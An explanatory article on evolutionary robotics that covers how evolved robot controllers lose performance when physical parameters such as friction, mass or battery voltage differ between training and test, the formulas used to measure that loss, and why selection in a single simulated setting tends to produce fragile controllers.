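# Robustness of evolved controllers to mismatch between training and test physical parameters

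## Evolved controllers and the physical parameters they are trained with

An evolved controller is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. It is usually a small neural network, and it is produced by repeated variation and selection instead of by a human designer. Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that machines able to learn would be too difficult for people to design and might instead emerge from mutation and selective reproduction (Floreano and Keller, 2010, *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*). The first experiments on autonomous robots followed in the early 1990s, and the field became known as evolutionary robotics.

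Every such search takes place under particular physical parameters, such as gravity, floor friction, body mass and motor strength. A controller's nominal setting is the set of values, or the distribution of values, under which it evolved. A parameter mismatch occurs when the controller later runs under different values, and its effect is measured as the share of nominal performance that the controller loses.

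### An evolutionary run, step by step

To evolve a controller that makes a simulated six-legged robot walk, the experimenter first decides how a string of numbers, the genome, translates into a controller. In the experiments that Floreano and Keller review, the genome encodes the connection strengths of a neural network whose input neurons receive the sensor readings and whose output neurons drive the motors. Simpler encodings also work. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) uses a genome of 36 numbers to set the amplitude, phase and duty cycle of each joint's rhythmic movement in an 18-motor walking robot.

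The run begins with a population of perhaps a hundred random genomes, so the first robots move at random. The simulator puts each robot on the ground, lets its controller drive it for a fixed time and gives it a score, called the fitness, which could be the distance walked. The algorithm then copies the genomes of the best walkers. It may combine parts of two genomes (crossover), and it makes small random changes to the copies (mutation). The new genomes form the next generation and go through the same test. The process repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of generations, until the allotted computing time runs out or the robots stop improving.

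The experimenter never has to specify how the robot should move its legs or calculate how changing one connection would alter the distance walked. But physics affects how the controller evolves only through the fitness score. If the simulated floor has more grip than any real floor, nothing in the evolutionary loop will reveal the mismatch.

Choosing the final controller by its highest recorded fitness is sound when every candidate faced identical conditions. When conditions vary from trial to trial, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018) point out in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* that the controller with the highest fitness is typically one that happened to encounter favourable conditions. They recommend post-evaluation, in which the experimenter tests finished candidates on a fixed set of new conditions that played no part in selection and keeps the candidate with the best average. Testing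 only the last generation requires fewer evaluations, but testing the best candidate of every generation can recover a good controller that evolution found early and later lost.

### The algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms differ in what they carry over from one generation to the next. In the simple (μ+μ) evolutionary strategy, each of μ parents produces one mutated offspring, and the best μ of all the parents and offspring become the new parents.

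CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, stores a bell-shaped probability distribution over genomes instead of a list of individuals. It draws candidates from this distribution, moves the centre towards the best of them and adjusts the spread. The search can therefore widen when good solutions are far away and narrow when they are close, as Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook *Neuroevolution*.

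The exponential natural evolution strategy, xNES, also works with a bell-shaped distribution. It belongs to the family that *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) describes, whose members try to raise the expected fitness of a random draw. If z is a genome drawn from a distribution with settings θ, and F(z) is its fitness, the quantity to maximize is

J(θ) = E[F(z)],

and the algorithm estimates from the sampled candidates which change in θ would increase J fastest, using a measure of distance suited to probability distributions (the "natural gradient").

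NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves both the wiring of a network and its connection strengths. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) introduced it in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. Its networks start with inputs connected directly to outputs and gain neurons and connections over the generations.

MAP-Elites instead returns a collection of controllers, called a repertoire. The user chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into cells. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives the procedure, which repeatedly picks a random occupied cell, mutates a copy of its solution, tests the result, and stores it in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. Cully and colleagues describe a gait by the share of time that each of the robot's six legs touches the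 ground. With five possible values per leg, this makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

### Which parameters can differ, and why

Some physical parameters, mainly gravity, friction and slope, belong to the robot's environment. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, vary slope and friction in a standard control problem where a cart must move back and forth to keep two hinged poles upright. The cart runs on a plane tilted by 0 to 15 degrees, with a friction coefficient between 0 and 0.30.

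Other physical parameters are properties of the body: its mass, mass distribution, limb length, and state of repair. Cully and colleagues study the extreme case, damage, by shortening one leg of their robot by half, cutting the power to a leg, and removing one or two legs.

The remaining parameters concern sensing and actuation. They include sensor noise, motor strength, the delay before a motor responds and battery voltage. Motor torque scales directly with battery voltage, so every joint weakens as the battery drains. The classes of parameters overlap, since a leg without power is both a damaged body and a failed actuator, but separating them is useful because a method that copes with a slippery floor may not cope with a missing leg.

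Physical parameters at test differ from those in training for several reasons, the most obvious of which is measurement error. A simulator needs values for friction, mass, inertia and air resistance, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that some of these are hard to measure precisely and can change over time. Wear loosens joints and alters stiffness, and temperature affects motors, sensors and batteries, so even a perfectly calibrated simulator would become less accurate as the robot aged.

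Simplified models cause errors that correcting parameter values cannot fully remove. When a real foot meets the ground, the materials deform, the friction depends on the sliding speed, and the contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computing time, simulators replace all this with point contacts, linearized friction laws or springs and dampers. No value of the friction coefficient will make a point contact behave in every respect like a rubber foot. In most simulators, motors also deliver the commanded torque at once, whereas a real motor lags and has dead zones in which small commands produce no movement.

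Finally, the robot may enter an environment unlike the one it was trained in. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, another chapter of the textbook by Risi and colleagues, gives the examples of a walking robot that encounters water or ice and a rocket that flies into turbulent air. In such cases, the simulator may have been accurate for the environment it modeled.

### Three things that are not parameter mismatch

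A little notation makes the distinctions easier. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings (positions and speeds), a the motor command and p the physical parameters. The next state is then

s′ = T(s, a; p),

where T stands for the laws of motion. The controller sees only its sensor readings, z = O(s; p), and computes a from them. A parameter mismatch is a change in p: the same command in the same state now has a different outcome, or the same state produces different readings.

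Random noise within a trial does not change p. The typical size of a sensor's errors is a physical parameter, but the individual errors are not. A controller evolved with small errors therefore faces a mismatch when tested with large ones, but not when tested with new errors of the same typical size. Noise and varying conditions also affect fitness estimates differently. As Pagliuca and Nolfi explain, when measurements are noisy, a controller still has a single true fitness, and the errors average out over repeated trials because they usually have zero mean and do not depend on the controller. Under varying conditions, a controller has a separate true fitness in each condition, and the effects are asymmetric and depend strongly on the controller. Averaging then gives a meaningful quantity, the expected fitness over all the conditions, but a good average can hide one condition in which the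 robot always falls.

New starting positions change only the initial state s. The robot begins in an unfamiliar posture, but the laws of motion are the ones it evolved under. A controller also gets some practice with different states during ordinary trials, because keeping a pole upright for a thousand steps takes it through many of them. Pagliuca and Nolfi write of robustness to "environmental" variation, a term that obscures the distinction between starting states and physical parameters. Their three tasks vary the initial state of the cart and poles, the place on the track where a simulated car starts, and the locations of a nest and the robots that forage around it, while gravity, friction and mass stay fixed. Milano and colleagues vary slope and friction together with the cart's starting state, so a single score from their test mixes both kinds of change.

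Mutating a controller's connection weights changes the controller but not the physics. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse because "parameters" in machine learning normally means the connection weights. Pagliuca and Nolfi call robustness to mutations and robustness to environmental changes qualitatively different. They allow that a controller that tolerates changes to its weights might also tolerate changes in its environment better than average, but this hypothesis needs to be tested experimentally, and evidence of one kind of robustness should not be treated as evidence of the other.

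### Robust and adaptive controllers

A robust controller performs well under changed physical parameters without modification, while an adaptive controller is modified or replaced after the change. The robot of Cully and colleagues is adaptive. It carries a repertoire of gaits evolved in simulation, and after it is damaged it tries some of them, updates its estimates of how well the others will work, and settles on one that works well enough. Milano and colleagues use "flexible" for a slower form of adaptation, in which a population evolves for more generations in the new conditions.

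Adaptation takes time and requires the robot to measure its own performance. Cully and colleagues' robot uses a depth camera to estimate its walking speed. Pagliuca and Nolfi observe that robustness is the only option when conditions change too fast, when nobody can monitor them closely enough, or when a period of trial and error would be impractical. A fair comparison between adaptation and robustness therefore has to state how many attempts the adaptive robot made before its score counted.

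A controller counts as robust if its program stays fixed, even if its behaviour changes with the physical parameters. Milano and colleagues give their network the slope and friction of the plane as inputs, so it can push harder uphill than on the flat. The network still counts as robust because its connection strengths don't change. Networks with internal feedback blur this distinction further, because they can in principle pick up similar information from the recent past without a dedicated sensor.

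### Simulation and the reality gap

Some experimenters have run the whole evolutionary loop on physical robots. Floreano and Keller describe a wheeled robot that evolved to return to its charging station over 200 generations of 100 individuals. Most researchers nevertheless evolve controllers in simulation, for practical reasons that Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007) give in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*. Evolution needs many trials, hardware breaks down, batteries run flat, and a half-evolved controller can wreck the robot or hurt a bystander. The number of trials alone often rules out hardware. One pole-balancing run by Pagliuca and Nolfi has a budget of 32 million trials, each of up to 1,000 steps at 50 steps per second. If every trial ran its full length, the run would take about twenty years on a single physical cart.

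The controller therefore evolves in a simulation that differs from the physical world. Researchers call this problem the reality gap, a term that commonly covers both the differences themselves and the loss of performance they cause. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" only for the differences, and "performance gap" for the difference between a given controller's scores in simulation and in reality. The distinction is useful because a robust controller may make a robot walk well even if the simulator modeled that robot badly, while a fragile one may fail because of a small modeling error.

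A controller that evolved in simulation normally faces some mismatch as soon as it runs on a real robot. Evolving it on hardware reduces the initial mismatch but does not eliminate it, since the battery still drains and the robot may leave the room where it evolved. Experimenters can also create a mismatch on purpose by changing a parameter in the simulator. If they lower the simulated friction by a third, they know exactly what has changed and by how much. On a physical robot, many quantities differ from the simulation at once, by unknown amounts, and some have no counterpart in the simulator, so poor walking does not by itself identify the parameter responsible.

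## How the loss of fitness under changed parameters is measured

Researchers have no agreed measure of robustness. Naya-Varela, Faina and Duro (2020) say in *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers* that the usual definition, performance in a novel environment, is too vague for comparing experiments. Experimenters instead choose among several formulas, and their choice can determine which of two controllers counts as more robust.

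In a hypothetical example, controllers A and B both evolved at the nominal friction and make the same simulated robot walk. Fitness is the distance in centimetres that the robot covers in a fixed time. The experimenter then lowers the friction in steps and records the average distance for each controller at each step.

| Friction (share of nominal) | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 500 |
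| 80% | 850 | 480 |
| 60% | 600 | 450 |
| 40% | 250 | 400 |
| 20% | 50 | 300 |

F(c, p) is the expected fitness of controller c under physical parameters p, and p₀ is the nominal setting. Unless stated otherwise, the test setting is 60% friction, where A scores 600, down from 1,000, and B scores 450, down from 500.

### Relative fitness and the normalized performance drop

Relative fitness is the fitness at test divided by the fitness in the nominal setting:

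R(c, p) = F(c, p) / F(c, p₀).

Relative fitness, which is fitness under the changed parameters divided by nominal fitness, is 0.60 for controller A and 0.90 for controller B. Naya-Varela and colleagues use this ratio in tests with altered limb sizes. Every controller scores 1 in the nominal setting, so strong and weak controllers fit on one graph. But the ratio doesn't show which controller performs better. A controller that moves only 10 cm on every floor also has a relative fitness of 1. B keeps more of its fitness than A, but A still walks 150 cm further on the slippery floor, so A is the better choice for that floor.

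The normalized performance drop expresses the same comparison as a loss:

D(c, p) = (F(c, p₀) − F(c, p)) / F(c, p₀) = 1 − R(c, p).

A's drop is 0.40 and B's is 0.10. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, compute D by taking the score in simulation as the nominal fitness and the score on physical robots as the test fitness. Since D has no units, they can average it over tasks with different scoring rules, but the result depends on the weighting. The mean of A's and B's drops is 0.25, while the two controllers together lose 450 of 1,500 cm, or 0.30. The mean weights both controllers equally, whereas pooling the distances gives A twice the weight of B.

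To judge how well a simulator predicts real performance, Ligot and Birattari use a related formula that divides by the score after the change, ((predicted − real) / real)². If the nominal score is the prediction, A's error rises from 0.44 at 60% friction to 361 at 20%, while its normalized drop rises only from 0.40 to 0.95. The squared error grows without limit as the real score approaches zero. Ligot and Birattari report its median, which a few extreme values barely affect.

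### Where zero lies

Suppose the experimenter adds a bonus of 500 points for staying upright, and both controllers earn it on both floors. The robots walk exactly as before. A's score now falls from 1,500 to 1,100 and B's from 1,000 to 950, so relative fitness rises to 0.73 for A and 0.95 for B. With a bonus of b, the ratio becomes

(F(c, p) + b) / (F(c, p₀) + b),

which approaches 1 as b grows. A large enough bonus therefore makes any controller look robust.

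Subtracting a constant from the scores can even reverse the order of A and B. If the experimenter counts only the distance beyond the first 440 cm, A's score falls from 560 to 160 and B's from 60 to 10, so A now keeps 29% of its score and B only 17%.

Published fitness functions often contain such constants. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) uses walking tasks that reward a robot for surviving as well as for moving forward. In one of the swarm tasks in Ligot and Birattari's data, the score starts at 24,000 and drops by one point for every robot in the wrong half of the arena at every time step. If the robots spent three times as long in the wrong half, raising the total subtracted from 2,000 to 6,000, the score would fall by only 18%, from 22,000 to 18,000.

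Ratios are easiest to interpret when a score of zero means that the robot achieved nothing, as with distance walked or items collected. For other scores, the experimenter can subtract what an inactive robot would earn. In the bonus example, subtracting those 500 points restores the ratios of 0.60 and 0.90. The experimenter has to measure this baseline separately in each setting, because an inactive robot may slide some distance down a steep, slippery slope.

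Negative scores are a worse problem, because they can make a decline look like an improvement. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, score a walking robot's stability as minus the amount it shakes, so a perfectly steady robot scores 0. If the score worsened from −0.20 to −0.25, relative fitness would be 1.25. Dividing the change by the absolute value of the nominal score corrects the sign, and the percentages in their tests at reduced supply voltage follow this convention. But the steadiest robots then have the smallest denominators, so a change from −0.01 to −0.02 counts as a 100% loss, although it is a fifth as large as the change from −0.20 to −0.25.

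The percentage of fitness retained is meaningless when a controller's score crosses zero, for example by falling from 100 to −50. Negative scores do occur in practice. Even the best controllers score below zero in two of the seven tasks in *Neuroevolution Is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* by Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022). In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) need positive scores for a measure that combines quality with diversity, so they add a constant to every score before dividing, but the result then depends on the constant.

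The plain difference F(c, p₀) − F(c, p) avoids the problem, since A loses 400 cm and B loses 50 cm whatever bonus the experimenter adds. However, the difference has units, so nobody can average centimetres walked with items collected. A loss of 50 cm is also most of the distance for a robot that walks 60 cm, but only 5% for one that walks 1,000 cm.

### Scores over a range of conditions

The measures so far compare two settings. To cover more, an experimenter can take the mean over a fixed post-evaluation set of n conditions:

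M(c) = (1/n) Σ F(c, pᵢ).

Over the five floors in the table, A averages 550 and B averages 426. Milano and colleagues compute such a mean from 1,000 conditions drawn uniformly at random from the stated ranges. Their fitness is the share of time steps for which the poles stay up, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For one analysis they instead use 729 systematically varied conditions. A systematic set can guarantee extreme combinations, such as the steepest plane with the highest friction, which random draws may rarely produce.

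The mean depends on how many conditions of each kind the set contains, and A has the better mean even though it barely moves at 20% friction. The worst case over a range P of parameter values exposes this:

W(c) = min F(c, p), for p in P.

The worst-case fitness is 50 for A and 300 for B, so B is now ahead. If the tests had stopped at 60% friction, the worst cases would have been 600 and 450, and A would have won. Widening the range can lower a controller's worst case but never raise it, so the worst case means little unless the range is also given. It also does not measure how common the worst condition is. When scores are noisy, the lowest of many measured averages tends to be too low, because it is partly due to bad luck. Retesting the apparent worst condition with new trials removes that bias.

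The area under the curve of fitness against a parameter is

AUC(c) = ∫ F(c, p) dp,

which an experimenter can approximate by joining the measured points with straight lines. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use it for changes in friction and body mass. With friction running from 0.2 to 1.0, A's area is 445 and B's is 346. Over the slippery half alone, from 0.2 to 0.6, the areas are 115 and 155, and B leads.

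The area also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If friction runs from a quarter of its nominal value to four times that value, the range below nominal is 0.75 wide on a linear axis and the range above is 3 wide, so the area gives four times as much weight to floors with extra grip. A logarithmic axis would weight both sides equally.

A repertoire's curve may not describe any single controller. At each changed value of gravity or motor strength, Chalumeau and colleagues test all the stored controllers and report the best score. A repertoire containing A and B would score 1,000, 850, 600, 400 and 300 on the five floors, although neither controller achieves all five scores alone. Such a curve describes an adaptive system that has already found the right controller for each floor, so the area under it is not comparable with the area under a fixed controller's curve.

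Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also count the controllers that clear a threshold. If F* is the best nominal fitness that any of the compared methods achieved, and q is 0.9 or 0.7, the count is

N(q, p) = number of controllers c with F(c, p) ≥ q · F*.

In the example, F* is 1,000. At 80% friction, A scores 850, which clears the 70% threshold but not the 90% one. B can never clear either, because even its nominal score is only 500. The count therefore avoids a weakness of relative fitness, which favours controllers with low nominal fitness. But the thresholds depend on the best nominal fitness that any method achieves. If a third method produced a controller with a nominal fitness of 1,300, the 70% threshold would rise to 910 and A would no longer count, although neither A nor the floor had changed. A count also favours methods that return many controllers, so the size of each collection should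 be reported with it.

### Rank inversion and regret

An experimenter who selects controllers in simulation may care less about how far scores fall than about whether the best controller stays the best. A rank inversion occurs when

F(A, p₀) > F(B, p₀) but F(A, p) < F(B, p).

Controller A still walks farther than controller B at 60% friction, but at 40% A walks only 250 cm and B walks 400 cm. Ligot and Birattari take many pairs of controllers and calculate the share that rank in the same order in simulation as in reality. Random guessing would order about half of the pairs correctly.

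Counting inversions treats a swap between near-equals like a swap between a good controller and a useless one. Regret measures the cost of the wrong choice. If nominal scores lead the experimenter to choose controller c from a pair, then

regret = (best fitness in the pair at p − F(c, p)) / best fitness in the pair at p.

Choosing A for its nominal score gives a regret of zero at 60% friction, (400 − 250) / 400 = 0.375 at 40%, and 0.83 at 20%. Because regret is a ratio, it also depends on where the fitness scale's zero is set. The 500-point bonus would reduce the regret at 40% friction to 0.17 without changing the inversion.

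Neither measure detects a drop in performance that all controllers share. If A fell to 10 cm and B to 5 cm, the ranking would be intact and the regret zero, even though both robots could hardly walk. Noise can also make two controllers of similar ability swap places in a single trial, which produces a false inversion. Most of the controllers in Ligot and Birattari's data ran only once on the physical robots, so some of the apparent inversions may be due to noise.

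### The choice of reference score

The most convenient nominal score is the one recorded when the evolutionary run selected the controller. It is usually too high, because selection favours candidates that were evaluated under favourable conditions by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the same effect in human decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated.

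Suppose k candidates have the same true fitness, and each receives one evaluation with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. On average, the best recorded score is too high by 0.85σ for k = 3 and by about 2σ for k = 30, according to the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. For k = 1,000, the excess is about 3.2σ.

If A was the best of 30 such candidates, with a true fitness of 1,000 and σ = 100, its recorded score would be about 1,200. Dividing the 600 cm that A walks on the slippery floor by this score would give a relative fitness of 0.50 instead of 0.60. Even on the original floor, new trials would average 1,000, an apparent loss of 17%. If evolution had averaged 25 evaluations per candidate, the standard deviation of the scores would have been 20, and A's recorded score would have exceeded its true fitness by only about 40.

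When the candidates' true values are further apart, a mediocre candidate needs more luck to win, so the excess shrinks, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Late in an evolutionary run, though, many candidates are slightly mutated copies of the same parents, so their true fitness is often similar.

Flageat and colleagues measured the inflation in four simulated walking tasks in which the robot's starting joint positions vary at random. They ran every controller in the final collections another 50 times and calculated

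(recorded score − re-evaluated score) / recorded score.

All the algorithms they compared lost performance on re-evaluation. Standard MAP-Elites, which evaluates each candidate once, lost significantly more of its total score in every task than a version that averages ten evaluations. The formula for this loss resembles the normalized performance drop, but gravity, friction and the robot's body were the same in both measurements. A drop calculated from the recorded score therefore includes both the luck in that score and the loss caused by changed parameters. In the example, luck accounts for 200 cm of the fall from 1,200 to 600 cm, and the changed parameters account for the other 400 cm.

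Scores in repertoires are especially prone to inflation. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) explains that once a lucky controller occupies a cell, only an even luckier or truly better one can displace it, so the recorded scores drift away from true performance. The paper's algorithm uses a quarter of each generation's evaluations to retest stored controllers, so with a budget of 128, it tests 96 new candidates and retests 32 old ones. According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), when each controller is evaluated only once, most controllers in the final collection are lucky and underperform.

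Re-evaluating a controller in the nominal setting gives a better reference than its recorded score. In their voltage tests, Nygaard and colleagues ran each chosen controller ten times at the original voltage and ten times at the reduced one, and reported the recorded score alongside both averages. The reference trials have to be separate from those used to select the controller. If an experimenter retests 30 finalists and keeps the one with the best average, selection makes that average too high as well, though by less. Using the same starting positions in both settings also removes some chance differences. Ligot and Birattari start the simulated swarm from the physical robots' starting positions.

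Neither kind of nominal score can separate a fragile controller from a difficult floor. A robot may slow down on ice because its controller copes badly, or because nothing with those feet can walk quickly on ice. For that question the right reference is a specialist, s, which evolved in the test setting:

F(c, p) / F(s, p).

If a specialist for 60% friction walks 640 cm, A reaches 94% of the distance known to be possible there, and most of its 40% drop is due to the floor. If the specialist walks 1,000 cm, A reaches only 60%, and the floor does not explain the loss. B reaches 70% in the first case and 45% in the second, so by this standard it does worse than A in both. Nygaard and colleagues made such a comparison by also evolving robots at the reduced voltage.

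A specialist is the best controller found by a finite search, so a poor search makes other controllers look more robust than they are. The search for the specialist therefore needs at least the same computing budget as the search for the controller under test, and several independent runs. The specialist's score also needs to be re-evaluated.

### What a sound report contains

A sound report gives the absolute fitness in both settings as well as the ratio. A reader can calculate every two-setting measure above from the four distances (1,000 and 600 for A, 500 and 450 for B), but cannot recover the distances from the ratios 0.60 and 0.90 alone. The distances show that B keeps a larger share of its fitness while A walks further in both settings. The report also has to state the fitness function, including its constants, and which reference score the ratio uses.

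Each score should be an average over repeated trials, reported with a measure of their spread. If single trials have a standard deviation of 100 cm and each setting gets ten independent trials, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 45 cm. B's loss of 50 cm would then be barely distinguishable from chance. A hundred trials in each setting would reduce the standard error to 14 cm.

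Repeated trials make the score of one controller more certain, but a claim about an evolutionary method needs several independent runs, each from a new random population. Controllers from the same run share ancestors and often weaknesses, so they do not count as independent results. Milano and colleagues ran 30 replications of each experiment, Naya-Varela and colleagues 20, and Chalumeau and colleagues five. The error bands in Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's friction and mass curves come from 32 evaluation seeds, so they show the uncertainty in the tested controllers' scores but not how much the results might differ in another run of the algorithm.

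Finally, the report must state which parameters changed, over what range and in what steps. Naya-Varela and colleagues, for instance, specify leg lengths of 5% and 10% above and below the original. Judged by mean fitness, a claim that A is more robust than B on slippery floors would be true down to 60% friction but false between 40% and 20%. Equal percentage changes in different parameters are not equally severe, since a 10% change in leg length may disrupt a gait that tolerates a 10% change in friction. If the budget allows, testing until the controller fails shows how much margin it has.

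## Why selection in one physical setting can produce fragile controllers

Suppose every robot in an evolutionary run walks on the same simulated floor. Selection then compares controllers only by F(c, p₀), where F(c, p) is again the expected fitness of controller c under physical parameters p, and p₀ is the nominal setting. Two controllers that walk equally far on that floor are equally likely to leave offspring, even if one would fall over on a floor with 5% less grip.

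Selection in one physical setting can still produce a robust controller. A network that keeps correcting the robot's posture from its sensor readings may cope with a slippery floor even without selection for that ability. But this robustness arises by chance, and selection acts against it when it reduces performance in the training setting.

### Three objectives for selection

An experimenter can select controllers for

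- nominal fitness, F(c, p₀);
- expected fitness, E[F(c, p)], with p drawn from a chosen distribution;
- worst-case fitness, min F(c, p), for p in a chosen range.

The mean and the worst case, used above to measure finished controllers, are used here to choose which controllers reproduce. Selecting for the worst case is the usual aim in robust reinforcement learning. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) describes this aim as finding the controller with the highest minimum reward over a set of possible laws of motion.

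Pagliuca and Nolfi list further options, such as rewarding small variation in fitness across conditions. That reward alone would favour a robot that stands still on every floor, so it needs to be combined with a reward for doing the task. In their own experiments, they use only expected fitness.

Average and worst-case fitness both take more trials to measure than nominal fitness, because the experimenter has to estimate them from a sample of settings. In Pagliuca and Nolfi's hypothetical fitness curves over a range of temperatures, the average over five random temperatures differs from the true mean by 0.036, and the average over ten by 0.021. The worst case is harder to estimate, since a small random sample will often miss the worst setting.

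### A specialist and a generalist

A simple family of curves shows how the objectives can disagree. Let p be friction as a multiple of its nominal value, so that p₀ = 1, and let

F(c, p) = h − k(p − p₀)².

Here h is the controller's nominal fitness and k measures how sharply fitness falls on either side. A specialist has h = 1.0 and k = 4, and a generalist has h = 0.9 and k = 1. For a mismatch of size d, the two are equal when

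1.0 − 4d² = 0.9 − d², so d = √(0.1/3) ≈ 0.18.

At that point both score 0.87. If friction is within 18% of nominal, the specialist is better, and beyond that the ranking inverts.

For the expected fitness, suppose that p has mean p₀ and standard deviation σ. Then

E[F(c, p)] = h − kσ².

Averaging therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the curvature k and to the square of the spread. The same holds approximately for other smooth curves when the spread is small, with −½F″(c, p₀) in place of k. The table compares the two controllers when friction is uniformly distributed within 25% or 40% of nominal, so σ² is a third of the squared half-width.

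| Objective | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal friction | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean, within 25% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Worst case, within 25% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean, within 40% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Worst case, within 40% | 0.36 | 0.74 |

When friction varies by up to 25% in each direction, the specialist does better on average, but the generalist does better in the worst case. The generalist has the better worst case once the range exceeds 18% in each direction, but the better average only from about 32%. Varying friction during evolution therefore does not guarantee a generalist, because selection on the mean will still pick the specialist if the range is narrow.

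All this assumes that the test floors are centred on the nominal one. If their mean lies a distance b away from p₀, the expected fitness becomes

E[F(c, p)] = h − k(σ² + b²),

and the generalist wins whenever σ² + b² exceeds 1/30. With real floors 15% more slippery than the simulated one on average, a standard deviation of about 10% is enough, compared with 18% before. With an offset above 18%, the generalist wins even if the floors do not vary at all. An experimenter who suspects an offset but doesn't know its direction can allow for it by training on a wider distribution, with variance σ² + b².

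That remedy works here because both curves peak at p₀. A third controller might have h = 0.95 and k = 4 but peak at 70% of nominal friction. It scores 0.59 on the nominal floor and loses to the generalist under any symmetric distribution around p₀, however wide. But it scores 0.95 on a floor with 70% of nominal friction, where the generalist scores 0.81 and the specialist 0.64. If the true friction is 70% of nominal, measuring it and evolving controllers at that value helps more than widening the range around p₀.

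### Jakobi's theory of what to vary

Friction is only one of many differences between a simulator and the world, and no one can list them all. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a method for deciding which simulator features to vary and by how much.

The experimenter begins by choosing a base set, the interactions between robot and environment that the behaviour depends on and that the simulator will model. It might include how the wheels respond to motor signals and how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. The simulator also contains what Jakobi calls implementation aspects, features with no basis in reality that are included because the program needs some value or rule to run. Suppose a real sensor pointed in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13, and the simulator always returns 7. The range belongs to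 the base set, but the constant 7 is an implementation aspect, and a controller that relies on it will probably fail on the robot.

For Jakobi, a controller transfers if the robot reliably performs the task in reality, even if its fitness is well below what it was in simulation. He gives two conditions that together are sufficient for this. The controller must be "base set exclusive", meaning that its behaviour depends on nothing in the simulator except the modelled interactions, and "base set robust", meaning that it tolerates the errors in the model of those interactions. If that model were perfect, the first condition would be enough.

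Random variation is supposed to enforce both conditions. The experimenter varies the implementation aspects so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on them succeeds in some trials and fails in others. The experimenter varies the base set aspects only a little, roughly by how wrong they believe the simulator to be. Since fitness is averaged over several trials, this amounts to selecting for expected fitness under a distribution of p that is wide for the implementation aspects and narrow for the base set aspects.

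The variation has to happen between trials. If the simulator adds noise at the same high level in every trial, controllers can evolve to depend on it. In experiments published in 1995, Jakobi found that controllers that used excess noise failed on the real robot. In the notation above, constant strong noise is a single setting p₀ with an unrealistic noise level, so the noise level should vary between trials along with everything else.

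One of Jakobi's experiments shows how crude the simulator can then be. A Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, drives down the stem of a T-shaped maze, passes a light on one side, and has to turn towards that side at the junction. Jakobi simulated the maze as two separate straight corridors. The virtual robot drove along the first, and then the program turned it through 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Within about 5 cm of that spot, the simulated infrared readings were sometimes at maximum, sometimes low and sometimes random, so no controller could use them reliably. From trial to trial, the corridors' width varied between 13 and 23 cm, and the wheels' behaviour and the sensors' response curve changed slightly.

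Jakobi tested one evolved network on the real robot, and it completed the task in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation. This is good evidence that a controller evolved in a very inaccurate simulator can transfer to a real robot, but weaker evidence that the random variation was responsible, because the experiment included no network evolved without that variation.

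Jakobi also acknowledges two practical difficulties with the theory. First, implementation aspects are often accidental by-products of the programming and hard to spot, and any that the experimenter overlooks stays constant, so controllers can evolve to exploit it. Second, if the variation is too great, no reliably fit controller evolves. In an earlier technical report with nearly the same title, Jakobi (1997) describes controllers that meet the conditions as "guaranteed" to cross the reality gap. The journal article omits that word and presents the hypothesis as a method to be judged by its results.

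### The overfitting account

Another explanation starts from the controller's flexibility. In supervised learning, a program fits a model to a set of training examples, and its designers then test it on new ones. A very flexible model can fit accidental features of the training examples, which makes it worse on the new ones. Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

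error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains on average because the model is too simple to represent the true pattern. Variance measures how much the fitted model would change with a different training set. A more flexible model usually has lower bias and higher variance.

Francesca, in a doctoral thesis on robot swarms, applied this to the reality gap and argued that evolutionary robotics may fail because its controllers have too much representational power. Ligot, Hasselmann and colleagues, in *Automatic design of robot swarms*, illustrate the analogy with a pair of graphs in which simulation replaces the training set and reality replaces the test set. As controllers become more complex, performance in simulation keeps improving, while performance in reality improves at first and then declines. Neural networks are among the more complex controllers, with low bias and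 high variance.

Evolution can exploit a simulator's peculiarities. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report that simulated robots commonly "explode", breaking their own joints, because this increases fitness by throwing the main body forward at high speed. They also found that the fitness of a four-legged robot's best simulated gait differed by more than 100% on the real robot. Other high-performing simulated gaits, evolved with a method that avoids poorly simulated behaviour, differed by less than 10%. The simulator was therefore accurate enough for some good gaits, but selection on simulated fitness alone had not chosen them.

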